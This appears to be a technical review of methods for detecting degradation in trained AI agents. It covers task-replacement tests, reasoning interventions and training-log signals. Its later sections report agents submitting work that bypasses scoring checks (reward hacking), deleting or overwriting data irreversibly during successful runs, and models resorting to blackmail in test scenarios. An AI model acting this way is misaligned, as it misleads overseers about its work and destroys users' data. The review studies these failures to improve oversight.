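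When the task description is replaced, some of the agent's new actions may be habits from a third task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes robot policies that respond to an altered instruction by carrying out a different demonstrated behaviour, but not the one requested. Because these policies drop the original behaviour, their source-action persistence could be close to zero. To detect this failure, a tester has to record which action replaced the old one and whether it suits the new task.

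### Requirements for a valid replacement

The new goal has to be achievable from the current position. If the shop has no red version, clicking blue could be a reasonable second choice. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed each case in the environment's software and confirmed that the recorded action led to the old goal and that another sequence of actions led to the new one.

The recorded action also has to be wrong for the new task. Tasks often share steps, such as going to the fridge to chill food, and an agent that repeats a shared step has not made an error. In the ALFWorld cases that involve placing an object, the recorded placement had to complete the old goal immediately and fail the new one. In WebShop, Liu and colleagues changed a single option, such as the colour, and kept the product, the price limit and the other requirements the same. Persistence measures only the next action.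 It does not predict whether the whole attempt will fail, because the agent can still correct some errors, such as a wrong colour, before buying.

Tests that change the instruction are hard to interpret when the correct action doesn't clearly depend on it. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), changes to the wording barely affected a robot model's performance. That could mean the model understood the new wording, matched a few keywords, or ignored the instruction. The paper considers keyword matching unlikely because its changes included rewritten keywords. Replacing the instruction with one that requires a different action would distinguish a model that ignores the instruction from one that understands rewordings.

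The surroundings can make the instruction redundant as well. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot policy that never saw the instruction. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that saw it. The scene usually showed what to do, so the second policy's success rate was almost no evidence of whether it used the instruction. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a robot model called π0.5 was tested without an instruction and succeeded in 31.6% of attempts on a set of tasks with clear visual cues and 5.8% on an ambiguous set. With the instruction, it succeeded in over 90% on both. Test cases should therefore come from situations in which at least two tasks are plausible and call for different actions.

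A tester who replaces the task should remove every copy of the old one from the prompt. ALFWorld prompts contain the task twice, so changing only one copy would give the agent two conflicting requests. Earlier reasoning can also contain the old task. The history of actions is harder to handle, because it shows an agent working towards the old goal, and removing it would change more than the task. If the history stays, the agent might finish the step it appears to have started, assuming that the new request applies afterwards. A tester could reduce this ambiguity by running the test at moments when the history fits both tasks equally well.

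When the task description changes, the rest of the environment has to stay the same. When Liu and colleagues restored ScienceWorld states, they required the same objects and legal actions and allowed temperatures to differ by no more than 0.1°C. They also used goals absent from the original fine-tuning data, so that the models could not simply recall a demonstrated solution. With unfamiliar goals, however, an agent may detect the change of task and still fail because it hasn't learned the new one.

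*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced nouns in robot instructions, or replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, and measured success at the original task. Both changes lowered success on one of its two benchmarks, which shows that the instruction mattered there. But this measure can't distinguish a policy that followed the altered instruction from one that became confused, because both would score low.

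Building valid cases takes specialist work, but testing a checkpoint with them takes little compute. Five responses to each of 458 cases require 2,290 single responses and no new episodes.

### Comparing the cost of one response under two tasks

Instead of sampling actions, a developer can score a recorded response under both tasks. The cost is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the average log-probability of the response's tokens, so a more probable response has a lower cost. The comparison is a ratio:

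ρ = cost under the replacement task / cost under the original task

A ratio of 1 means that changing the task did not change this response's score. Unlike cross-scoring, which replaces the whole context and scores only the reasoning, this test replaces only the task and scores both the reasoning and the action.

Liu and colleagues use the ratio in a training method called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL). It compares the current ratio with the ratio for the same response before fine-tuning, and adds 0.3 times this penalty to the training loss:

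penalty = max(0, log ρ before fine-tuning − log ρ now)

Suppose that a response initially has a loss of 0.50 under its own task and 0.80 under another, so ρ is 1.6. After fine-tuning, the losses are 0.10 and 0.12, and ρ is 1.2. The response has become more probable under both tasks, but its loss has fallen by a larger proportion under the wrong one, so the penalty is log 1.6 − log 1.2, or about 0.29. If the second loss had fallen only to 0.16, ρ would still be 1.6 and there would be no penalty.

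The ratio ρ can mislead when negative log-probabilities are very low. If a one-token action has a negative log-probability of 0.01 under the right task and 0.02 under the wrong one, ρ is 2, which suggests that the agent is sensitive to the task. But the action's probabilities are 99% and 98%, so the agent would almost always take it under either task. Tokens that merely repeat the request can also dominate the average, which is why an earlier version of the paper excluded restated task text from the penalty.

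A falling cost gap isn't always a sign of a fault either. In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave an agent written advice during GRPO and compared the cost of successful responses with and without that advice. The gap shrank by 38.3% over 50 steps, and they conclude that the model had learned the advice. Their test used only 24 rollouts from two ALFWorld games, but the reasoning is sound for advice that applies to every episode. A model can't learn information that changes between episodes in the same way, such as whether the next customer will want red or blue. A shrinking gap is therefore more worrying when the hidden or replaced text contains information that is available nowhere else.

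Adding the penalty improved *out-of-distribution success*, the success rate on types of task that Liu and colleagues had held out of training. In ALFWorld, for example, they held out chores that involve cooling an object or placing two objects. The fine-tuning figures below are averages over the three environments, and all figures are means of three training runs:

| Training | Environment | Standard | With task perturbation |
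|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B | Average | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B | Average | 47.1% | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B | Average | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| GRPO, Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 46.7% | 59.4% |
| GRPO, Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 22.3% | 26.7% |
| GRPO, Qwen3-4B | WebShop | 70.4% | 74.5% |

The gains under reinforcement learning were 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 percentage points. Only the first was large compared with the variation between runs, since the standard deviations in ScienceWorld and for the standard WebShop runs were between 4 and 5 points.

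The comparison with the starting ratio seems to matter. Liu and colleagues tried three other penalties that raise a response's loss under the wrong task without using the starting value. For Qwen3-14B, all three gave lower average success than ordinary fine-tuning. A response may suit both tasks, in which case training the model to treat it as wrong for one of them could do harm. TPNLL penalizes the model only if the distinction between the tasks becomes weaker than it was at the start.

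Liu and colleagues chose each replacement from the ten tasks worded most like the original. This worked better than choosing at random, probably because random replacements are too easy to tell apart from the original. If a request for a blue shirt is replaced with one for a laptop, a model can keep the ratio high by using the product type alone. With a request for a red shirt as the replacement, the model has to use the colour, which the next click depends on.

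The reinforcement learning version takes responses with a negative advantage, copies 30% of them into the context of a similar task, and trains the model to make them less probable there too. The benefit may therefore come partly from the additional negative examples. A run that added the same copies under their original tasks would test this. The method can also penalise a correct response. For example, a response that puts a mug on the shelf fails the task "put the mug on the desk", but it is correct when copied into the similar task "put the mug on the shelf".

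Task perturbation lowered final persistence from 12.6% to 8.6% in ALFWorld, from 2.6% to 1.1% in ScienceWorld, and from 34.8% to 28.4% in WebShop. These drops are smaller than one might expect from the success rates. In ALFWorld and WebShop, most of the rise in persistence during training remained.

### Attention to the task description

Attention weights determine how much each token in a language model draws on each earlier token. The model computes them in every layer, in many parallel units called heads. Liu and colleagues measured how much attention the tokens of a response gave to each token of the task description, averaged over all layers and heads. They used the same 500 prompts and responses per environment at every checkpoint, so changes in what the agent wrote could not affect the result.

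Attention to the task declined overall during fine-tuning, and attention to the current observation increased. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, more than half of the attention heads gave the task less attention after 800 updates than before. In the median combination, 76.9% of heads did. GRPO on Qwen3-4B also reduced attention to the task in all three environments, and task perturbation made the reduction smaller.

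The amount of direct attention to the task is weaker evidence than a changed or unchanged action, because tokens later in the prompt can carry the task's information. Suppose the user requests a red shirt and the product page lists several colours. When the model processes the word "red" on the page, it can draw on the request and mark that option as the one the user wants. When the model generates its response, it can then get this information from the page without attending to the request. Direct attention to the task would be low, but changing the colour in the request would still change the click.

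Information about the task can also reach later tokens indirectly when the model restates the task, because they can attend to the copy in the response instead of the original. Attention is a share of a fixed total, so a model that learns to attend more to observations attends less to everything else. Liu and colleagues measured attention and persistence on separate cases and describe the association between them as purely descriptive. Measuring attention can help locate changes in a model's processing, but a decline in attention to the task description should prompt a replacement test rather than count as a failure.

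### Changing the environment instead

A tester can also keep the task description and change what the model sees. When *LIBERO-PRO* removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot model still reached for the place where it normally stood, which shows that the policy did not check whether the object was there. *LA4VLA* (2026) replaced the camera image with another view of the same scene. With the normal image, a robot model moved in clearly different directions for opposite instructions, but with the substitute, one measure of the separation between those movements fell from 0.55 to 0.05. The model's apparent instruction-following had depended on a familiar pairing of image and instruction, so a test that replaced the instruction but always used the normal image would have overestimated its robustness.

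A language agent may also have to notice a change that no single observation reveals. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent receives three groups of scheduling tools that do the same job under different names, but only one group works at a time. The working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn run. The descriptions stay the same, so the agent has to infer the change from failed calls.

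At the later two points, Ye resumes the same session in three ways: the working group switches to one that worked earlier, switches to one that has never worked, or stays the same. The unchanged branch serves as a control, because an agent may use the wrong tools even without a switch. These are the results for the branches at turn 40, where "missed" means that the agent did not call the working group at all during a turn:

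| Model | Missed, no switch | Missed, switch to a new group | Turns completed after that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 0% | 39% | 60% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 6% | 34% | 66% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 19% | 57% | 39% |
| gpt-5.5 | 2% | 13% | 87% |

When nothing had changed, gemini-3.5-flash-lite still missed the working group in 19% of turns, so without the control, all of its 57% would look like a failure to adapt.

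Ye's main score multiplies the shares of tool calls that went to the working group of tools after each change. After the switch to a new group, gpt-5.5 scored 0.14 and deepseek-v4-pro scored 0.38, even though gpt-5.5 completed more turns. Gpt-5.5 often called the working tools alongside the others, which wastes calls but still completes the task. Deepseek-v4-pro tended to settle on one group early and keep using it, so it did very well in some runs and very badly in others. A low score can therefore mean either that a model calls extra tools as a precaution or that it sticks with one group out of habit, and the completion rate helps distinguish the two.

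When Ye told the agents to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch after a failure, gpt-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and deepseek-v4-pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models barely improved. For at least the first two, the low scores reflected a default way of working rather than an inability to change.

Set-shifting and task replacement detect different faults. An agent could pass Ye's test by following success and failure messages while ignoring the details of the request, and an agent that follows every change in the request could still keep calling a broken tool. Ye tested finished models rather than checkpoints from a training run, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning strengthens these habits. A developer could find out by running the same schedule of changes at several checkpoints, including the unchanged branch each time to separate rigidity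 from ordinary mistakes.

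## Reasoning that mentions the task and actions that follow it

A replacement test examines what an agent does, and cross-scoring examines what it writes. Neither shows whether the reasoning brought about the action, which matters to anyone who reads traces to find out why an agent acted. Three imaginary agents on the grid maps show that these are separate properties:

| Agent | Reasoning depends on the map | Action depends on the map | Action depends on the reasoning |
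|---|---|---|---|
| Describes each map accurately, then always moves right | Yes | No | No |
| Writes the same paragraph for every map, then moves towards the goal | No | Yes | No |
| Writes "go left" or "go right" at random, then obeys | No | No | Yes |

The agent that writes a direction at random doesn't use the map, so moving the goal doesn't change how often it goes left. But if a tester replaces "go left" with "go right" in its reasoning, it goes right.

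An agent can also describe each map and move correctly, yet make the same move on a given map whatever reasoning text came before it. Neither cross-scoring nor task replacement would detect this. The user still gets the right move, but a developer who monitors the traces for early signs of trouble would be reading text that has no influence on the agent's behaviour.

### A correct restatement before a wrong action

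Liu and colleagues report a case in which a model's reasoning mentions the task but its next action ignores it. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was at a drawer in ALFWorld, holding a phone, when they replaced the recorded task with "put two cellphone in safe". The model restated the new task correctly, then put the phone in the drawer, repeating the recorded action. A replay in the environment confirmed that the model could have completed the new task from there in seven actions, starting by going to the safe.

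Cross-scoring would probably rate this trace as strongly input-dependent, although Liu and colleagues did not test it on this trace. A single task-specific word can bring a trace close to the maximum score, and this trace mentions both the phones and the safe. The action involving the drawer would not lower the score, because cross-scoring leaves out actions.

Liu and colleagues had trained the model to restate tasks. To collect demonstrations, they told GPT-5.4 to begin each response by restating the task. They kept only the successful episodes and used them to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of the three environments. Attention to the task description still fell over the 800 updates, and source-action persistence still rose in all three environments between updates 20 and 800.

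The rise in persistence is the stronger evidence of the two. It shows that restating the task did not prevent the problem, though it may have reduced it. A likely reason is that the model can learn copying the task and continuing a familiar sequence of actions as separate skills. The run used supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning would teach a model to act on what it restates.

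### Acknowledging a missing task and acting anyway

A similar gap appears when Liu and colleagues replace the task with a meaningless placeholder. They had GPT-5.4 read each response that ended in an action and judge whether the model had openly acknowledged that task requirements were missing. It also judged whether the action depended on the missing details, as buying a particular colour does. The WebShop results were:

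| Model | Actions without a task | Acknowledged missing requirements | Of those, action depended on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 960 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 926 | 72.8% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 921 | 48.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 992 | 44.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 946 | 1.4% | 38.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged that information was missing in 920 of its 960 actions, but asked the user for it in only 3% of all its WebShop responses. In one response, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was not stated, inferred from its own earlier selection of grey curtains that the user wanted grey, and bought them.

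These percentages depend on a language model's labels. When GPT-5.4 labelled 150 responses a second time, 96% of the acknowledgement labels and 94% of the action labels matched the first set. The labels could still be wrong, since the model could make the same mistake both times. The low figure for GPT-5.6-Sol may simply reflect its short visible analysis, which left less room to mention the problem. Its responses contained a median of 106 characters of visible analysis, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

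In ScienceWorld, the text Qwen3.5-Plus wrote varied more with the situation than its decision to act did. It acknowledged missing requirements in 23% of its actions when recent events suggested an obvious next step, and in 62% when it still had to choose an object or procedure. The share of responses in which it acted fell only from 96% to 88%. A measure of how the text changes between situations would therefore overstate how well the agent's behaviour adapts.

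### Thought collapse in vision-language agents

An agent's reasoning and actions can also stop depending on the input at the same time. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train agents on a card game, giving them both images and text. The agent sees four playing cards and tries to build a formula that equals 24, adding one number or operator per turn. It earns 10 points for a correct formula and loses 1 for an illegal move or a wrong formula.

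During training, the reasoning quickly lost its variety. Later versions of the agent wrote that they should append "10" to the formula, and then played 10, in positions that called for different moves. Wei and colleagues call this *thought collapse*. It also occurred in a larger model with 13 billion parameters and when they trained for twice as long. It rarely occurred in simpler card games that usually take no more than five steps.

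Unlike template collapse, thought collapse also removes the variation within a task, so an entropy monitor would have a good chance of detecting it. The failure was also visible in the success rate, since the agent won 3.0% of games before reinforcement learning and 2.5% after.

Wei and colleagues blame a reward that depends only on the final action. The update still changes the reasoning, because the algorithm calculates an action's probability from both the reasoning tokens and the action tokens. In a long game that the agent nearly always loses, the reward gives little information about which thoughts were good, and errors accumulate.

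In their remedy, GPT-4o checks each of the agent's thoughts and rewrites it if necessary, using a program that finds valid formulas. The agent learns to imitate the rewritten thoughts while PPO continues to train its actions. Its success rate rose to 17.5%, compared with 11.0% for imitation without reinforcement learning and 13.5% when GPT-4o itself played with the program's help.

This gain does not isolate the cause, because the rewritten thoughts also taught the agent how to solve the game. Without the program, correction brought no improvement. In a more informative experiment, the agent's reasoning tended to collapse again when the weight on imitation was gradually reduced during training, which suggests that training on outcomes was pushing it toward collapse. Scoring the agent's thoughts numerically instead of correcting them raised its total reward somewhat but not its success rate.

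The gain also does not prove that the agent's moves followed from its thoughts. The same parameters produce both, so practice at writing correct thoughts could have directly improved how the agent reads the cards. A tester has to change a particular trace to find out whether it influences a particular action.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the action

In such an intervention, the tester keeps the context fixed, alters the reasoning and makes the model choose an action immediately afterwards. The tester can cut the reasoning short (truncation), insert errors or meaningless filler (corruption), or substitute reasoning from another situation (a swap). In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues used truncation and both kinds of corruption to test whether models' answers depended on their reasoning. Later studies apply these methods to agents.

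In the example of the phone in the drawer, a tester could locate the fault by editing the model's reasoning to keep the restated task but follow it with a plan to carry the phone to the safe. If the model then went to the safe, the original failure lay in its plan or the lack of one. If it still used the drawer, the failure lay in the step from reasoning to action.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested agents that manage files, some of them locked. The agent must archive the unlocked log files and leave the locked ones alone. From time to time, a message announces that a file's lock has changed, without giving its new state, so the agent has to work it out from the history. At 400 saved decision points, Mouseli and Moayedi varied the text before Qwen3-8B's next command and counted how many of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one:

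| Text before the command | Attempts that hit a locked file |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% |
| The model's own reasoning for this decision | 6% |

The figure for reasoning from another episode is based on only 28 attempts. Even so, the comparison with the dots shows that the benefit came from the reasoning's content, not just from having more text to process.

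They then built 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, the model never moved the locked file. When they inserted reasoning written for the unlocked version, the model moved the locked file in 43 pairs, although the context still listed it as locked. That is almost as often as when the file really was unlocked (45 pairs).

Editing only the statements about the lock in the reasoning trace changed the move in just one pair. The action apparently followed the plan in the trace, not the facts. A tester who corrupted a fact but left the plan intact could therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no influence.

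A swap also needs two traces that lead to different actions. In a harder version, where the lock had changed since its state last appeared in the history, Qwen3.5-9B with its own reasoning moved the file in 7 of 303 pairs when the file was locked and in 12 when it was unlocked. Swapping the traces reversed the two figures, but they were too close to show much about whether the model followed its reasoning.

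In robot models, the influence of reasoning on actions can differ between systems and between parts of a trace. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a method that steers a model towards correct reasoning as it writes. In a driving model, it raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0% and cut the collision rate by 30.4% in difficult scenes. In DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, it raised the accuracy of statements about whether the arm held an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success barely changed. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA by swapping object names in its reasoning while leaving the instruction intact. Karnik and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the model's actions were sensitive to which object the reasoning named but not to spatial terms or the order of steps.

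### Actions settled before the reasoning ends

An intervention can fail to change an action because the model had already settled on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured when gpt-oss-20b settled on its actions in a small grid world with a key and a locked door. They stopped its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction each time. In the median decision, its preferred direction stopped changing 49% of the way through the trace. Where they could identify a sentence announcing the choice, the preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

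The first half of the trace may have influenced the model's choice. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, and early in the trace the model gave its eventual choice a probability of only 0.35. If a tester cut off the last 40% of such traces, most actions would stay the same, but this would not show that the reasoning had no effect on them.

Timing also affected how easily new text could change the choice. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched when the probability of its eventual action was below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time when it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

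Some decisions may form before the model writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two reasoning models to predict whether they would call a software tool. Using activations from just before the first reasoning token, the classifier scored above 0.90 on both benchmarks tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then shifted the activations towards or away from a tool call. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool adjusted the volume. Normally, the model explained that it could not play music. When its activations were shifted towards a tool call, it argued for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

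Being able to predict a decision before the model reasons doesn't prove that the model has already made it. If no available tool fits the request, a classifier could predict the outcome from the request alone, even if the model needed its reasoning to reach that outcome. The shift in activations also continued while the model wrote, so its effect can't be attributed solely to the model's state before reasoning. On one benchmark, the strongest shift towards a tool call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning and 29% without, which suggests that the shift worked partly through the reasoning.

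For the same reason, a successful swap does not show where a decision originated. An agent might choose "right" before writing, record that choice in its trace, and then act on what it wrote. Replacing "right" with "left" would change the action, even though the text only relays an earlier choice and the explanation beside it could be invented.

A further difficulty is that the model may write a deleted reason again when it continues. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore generate many continuations and measure the effect on the outcome when the reason is absent throughout. In test scenarios where models resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model blackmailed, even though they read like a motive.

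### How the influence of reasoning changes in training

A developer looking for degradation needs to know whether the link between reasoning and action weakens during training. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this at successive checkpoints in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a benchmark of software tools. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) At each decision, the paper compares the action the model chose after reasoning with the one it chose when made to skip the reasoning.

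Actions chosen with and without reasoning improved together, so the advantage of reasoning first stayed roughly constant. The two actions also agreed more often as training went on. When the researchers swapped in a truncated trace that supported a different action, later checkpoints more often kept the action they would have chosen without reasoning. The same trend appeared under reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that long agent prompts make the next action easy to predict directly, and they found no comparable rise in agreement on question sets with short prompts.

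This resistance is ambiguous because the substitute traces were drawn at random from other situations. A trace might mention objects that were not present, and a better model should ignore it. The matched histories of Mouseli and Moayedi avoid much of this problem because the inserted reasoning is wrong about only one fact. Running matched swaps at several checkpoints would show more clearly whether the agent is losing the ability to act on its reasoning.

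Direct prediction is also harmless when it gives the right action. It becomes a concern on unfamiliar tasks, where it is less reliable and where the models more often kept the action they would have chosen without reasoning. To reduce direct prediction, the researchers removed the training signal from the action tokens in 30% of examples and kept it on the reasoning. With GRPO, success on held-out tasks rose by 2 to 8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and environment.

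## Failures that tests of input sensitivity miss

An agent can read its task correctly, reason about it and act on that reasoning while still getting worse. It may try to satisfy the scoring program instead of the user's goal, solve a smaller range of tasks than it used to, or destroy files on the way to a correct result. Bugs in the training software can also corrupt the updates without making the agent less responsive to its input.

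### Reward earned without doing the task

Tests of input sensitivity can miss *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting a weakness in the environment or the scoring instead of doing the task. Replacing the task description might expose an agent that uses the same exploit on every task. A more capable agent inspects each task, finds out what that task's check accepts and produces exactly that. If a tester replaced the task, this agent would switch to a different exploit and pass the test. Cross-scoring would also match its reasoning to the right task, because the reasoning refers to that task's files and tests.

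In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted such attempts on 20 large software projects, each estimated to take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each project, for 1,300 runs, then used a language model to help rate how suspicious each run was. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one action that resembled an exploit, and in 10.2% (132 runs) it submitted work that clearly bypassed the checks.

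They also classified the causes of failure in part of the data. Excluding crashes and unclear cases, 81 of 526 failures (15.4%) were reward hacking. Their rule gave cheating priority over every other cause, so this figure includes every failure that involved cheating, even if the run might have failed without it.

GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Results also varied with the software around the model. Reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's classified failures with one agent program and 24% with another. A rate measured in one set-up is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another.

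None of the 132 bypasses earned any reward. This result is partly circular, because the audit finds only exploits that leave a trace in the record or trigger a check, and it would count any other exploit as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. They also tested finished models, so the results don't show whether training made the behaviour more common. During training, checks withhold reward only from the exploits they catch, so any exploit they miss gets the same advantage as honest work.

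METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider the figures robust, but the difference between them comes entirely from how the scorers classified cheating.

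One remedy is to check the outcome in a way the agent can't see or influence. Most *SWE-Marathon* tasks give the agent visible tests and reserve stricter hidden ones for the final score. Some also compare the program's behaviour with that of an existing implementation. Before accepting a task, the developers let another agent search for ways to pass without doing the work. A growing gap between scores on visible and hidden tests would be a usable sign of hidden degradation.

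A test can accept a correct solution and reject an agent that does nothing, yet still be invalid. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran both controls on automatically generated tasks, and a separate review still found invalid tests that had passed them.

A simpler method compares reward with task success. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained small grid-world agents with PPO and raised a warning when average reward exceeded 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. The rule can catch an agent that collects bonuses for intermediate steps without finishing the task. It gave false alarms in simulated running tasks, which have no separate test of success. It also can't work when the reward is the success check, as for many language agents, because an exploit then raises both. Developers therefore need to audit a sample of successful runs as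 well as failed ones.

### Narrowed ability

Training can make an agent more reliable on some tasks and unable to do others. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If an agent has a success probability p on a task and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an agent starts with a 20% chance on each of ten tasks. After training, it always solves five of them and never solves the other five:

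| Attempts per task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 49% | 50% |
| 4 | 59% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 50% |

The success rate has more than doubled, but the agent has lost the ability to solve half of the tasks. It may still read every task correctly and adapt its actions to each, so a test of input sensitivity may not show any change.

In practice p is unknown. If c of n attempts succeed, the standard estimate is the probability that k attempts drawn from those n include a success:

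pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 successes in 16 attempts, pass@8 is 96%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the first formula would give only 90%, which is too low on average.

Evidence on whether reinforcement learning narrows ability is mixed, and most of it comes from single-turn reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their starting models when both had few attempts, but fewer when both had many. Yu and colleagues' finding that trained models used fewer correct strategies fits this pattern. But in *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on a broader mix of problems, and it outperformed its starting model at many different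 numbers of attempts. It also solved some problems that the starting model never solved.

Training logs contain some evidence about agents' coverage, because pass@k with k equal to the group size is the share of groups with at least one success. In the ALFWorld run that Zhu and colleagues reported for FAULT, that share rose from about 54% in the first 20 updates to 94% in the last 20, so coverage grew on the training tasks. We can't tell from the log whether the starting model would have caught up if given hundreds of attempts, or how coverage changed on other kinds of task.

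A high pass@k can also reflect luck. An agent that moves at random will eventually cross a small FrozenLake map, so its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Pass@k is most informative for tasks where guessing is very unlikely to succeed.

### Comparing runs before and after training

Comparing results on the same tasks before and after training shows which ones the agent no longer solves. The average success rate doesn't show this, because it rises by the same amount whether the agent gains 17 tasks and loses none or gains 40 and loses 23.

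*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a coding agent with 8 billion parameters, trained on short Python exercises. The agent made three attempts at each of 100 software repair tasks before training and three after. After training, it solved 18 tasks it had not solved before and failed one it had previously solved. This is good evidence against a broad loss of ability on these tasks, although three attempts are too few to reveal a decline in pass@k for large k.

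They also compared the agent's behaviour, and did the same for a second run that started from the same model but trained on freelance-style tasks:

| Measure | Python exercises | Freelance-style tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per run | +32% | −11% |
| Tool calls per run | +31% | −8% |
| Phrases of self-correction | +81% | −59% |
| Reward during training | 0.47, peak of 0.51, then 0.14 | 0.54, rising to 0.73 |
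| Average score on test tasks | 0.19 to 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.22 |

The test scores come from software repair in the first training run and financial research in the second. Both agents improved, but one agent's runs became longer and the other's became shorter, so a change in length is not in itself a sign of degradation.

In the first run, reward collapsed after the checkpoint that produced these gains. The agent had been thinking more and taking more turns while its reward stayed level, until about 80% of its attempts ran out of time. Raoof and colleagues attribute the collapse to the same pressure to explore that produced the earlier gains. If so, a developer could not have used trace length alone to decide when to stop training. The timeout rate is a more direct sign of this failure, and it stayed between 18% and 36% in the second run.

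Timeouts can also distort the comparison. The average score for software repair fell from 0.65 to 0.54 among attempts that produced a score, but rose from 0.19 to 0.33 when timeouts and errors were counted as zero. The share of attempts that produced a score therefore roughly doubled, from about 29% to 61%. The newly completed attempts were mostly on harder tasks, which lowered the average among scored attempts even though the agent had improved.

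Repetition is another warning sign that developers can measure in logs. In *SWE-Marathon*, one agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With Claude Code, the success rate was 41.9% in the runs with the least repetition and 3.2% in those with the most. Harder tasks probably cause both repetition and failure, so a fair comparison between checkpoints has to use the same tasks.

When a comparison reveals a new failure, the developer needs to know whether the agent tends to fail this way across tasks or only has difficulty with one. Huang and colleagues test this with "sibling" tasks, which keep the condition suspected of causing the error but change other features, such as the subject, data or file format. For example, if an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never saves its report, a sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the results to a file. If they test at least three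 siblings and the same error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, they classify it as agent behaviour. Showing that the condition matters would also require matched tasks without it. Because the method starts from failed runs, it would not find harm in a run that had passed the check.

### Harm and unnoticed errors in successful runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. The agent deleted the largest directory it could find, finished the build and passed the check. The directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. A test of input sensitivity would not flag the deletion, because the agent was responding directly to an error message.

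The study covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software repair and 102 on biological data analysis. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. They counted something as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. The annotators agreed well on the location of the first mistake (kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

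Agents made mistakes in 44% of solved software tasks and 23% of solved terminal tasks. Of all runs with at least one mistake, 30.5% still succeeded. In software tasks, agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed the mistake. In terminal tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they noticed it and 16% when they did not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to the environment, because failing tests in software projects expose errors that the agent overlooks in its reasoning. They describe these results as directional, since the samples are smaller than for their main findings.

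A separate audit searched for unsafe actions, using language models to judge each candidate action in the context of the whole run. It found 65, most of which overwrote files, deleted data or damaged databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged a risk in only 3%. Human labelers had marked the step as correct in 54% of cases, because they were judging progress on the task. A pattern search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

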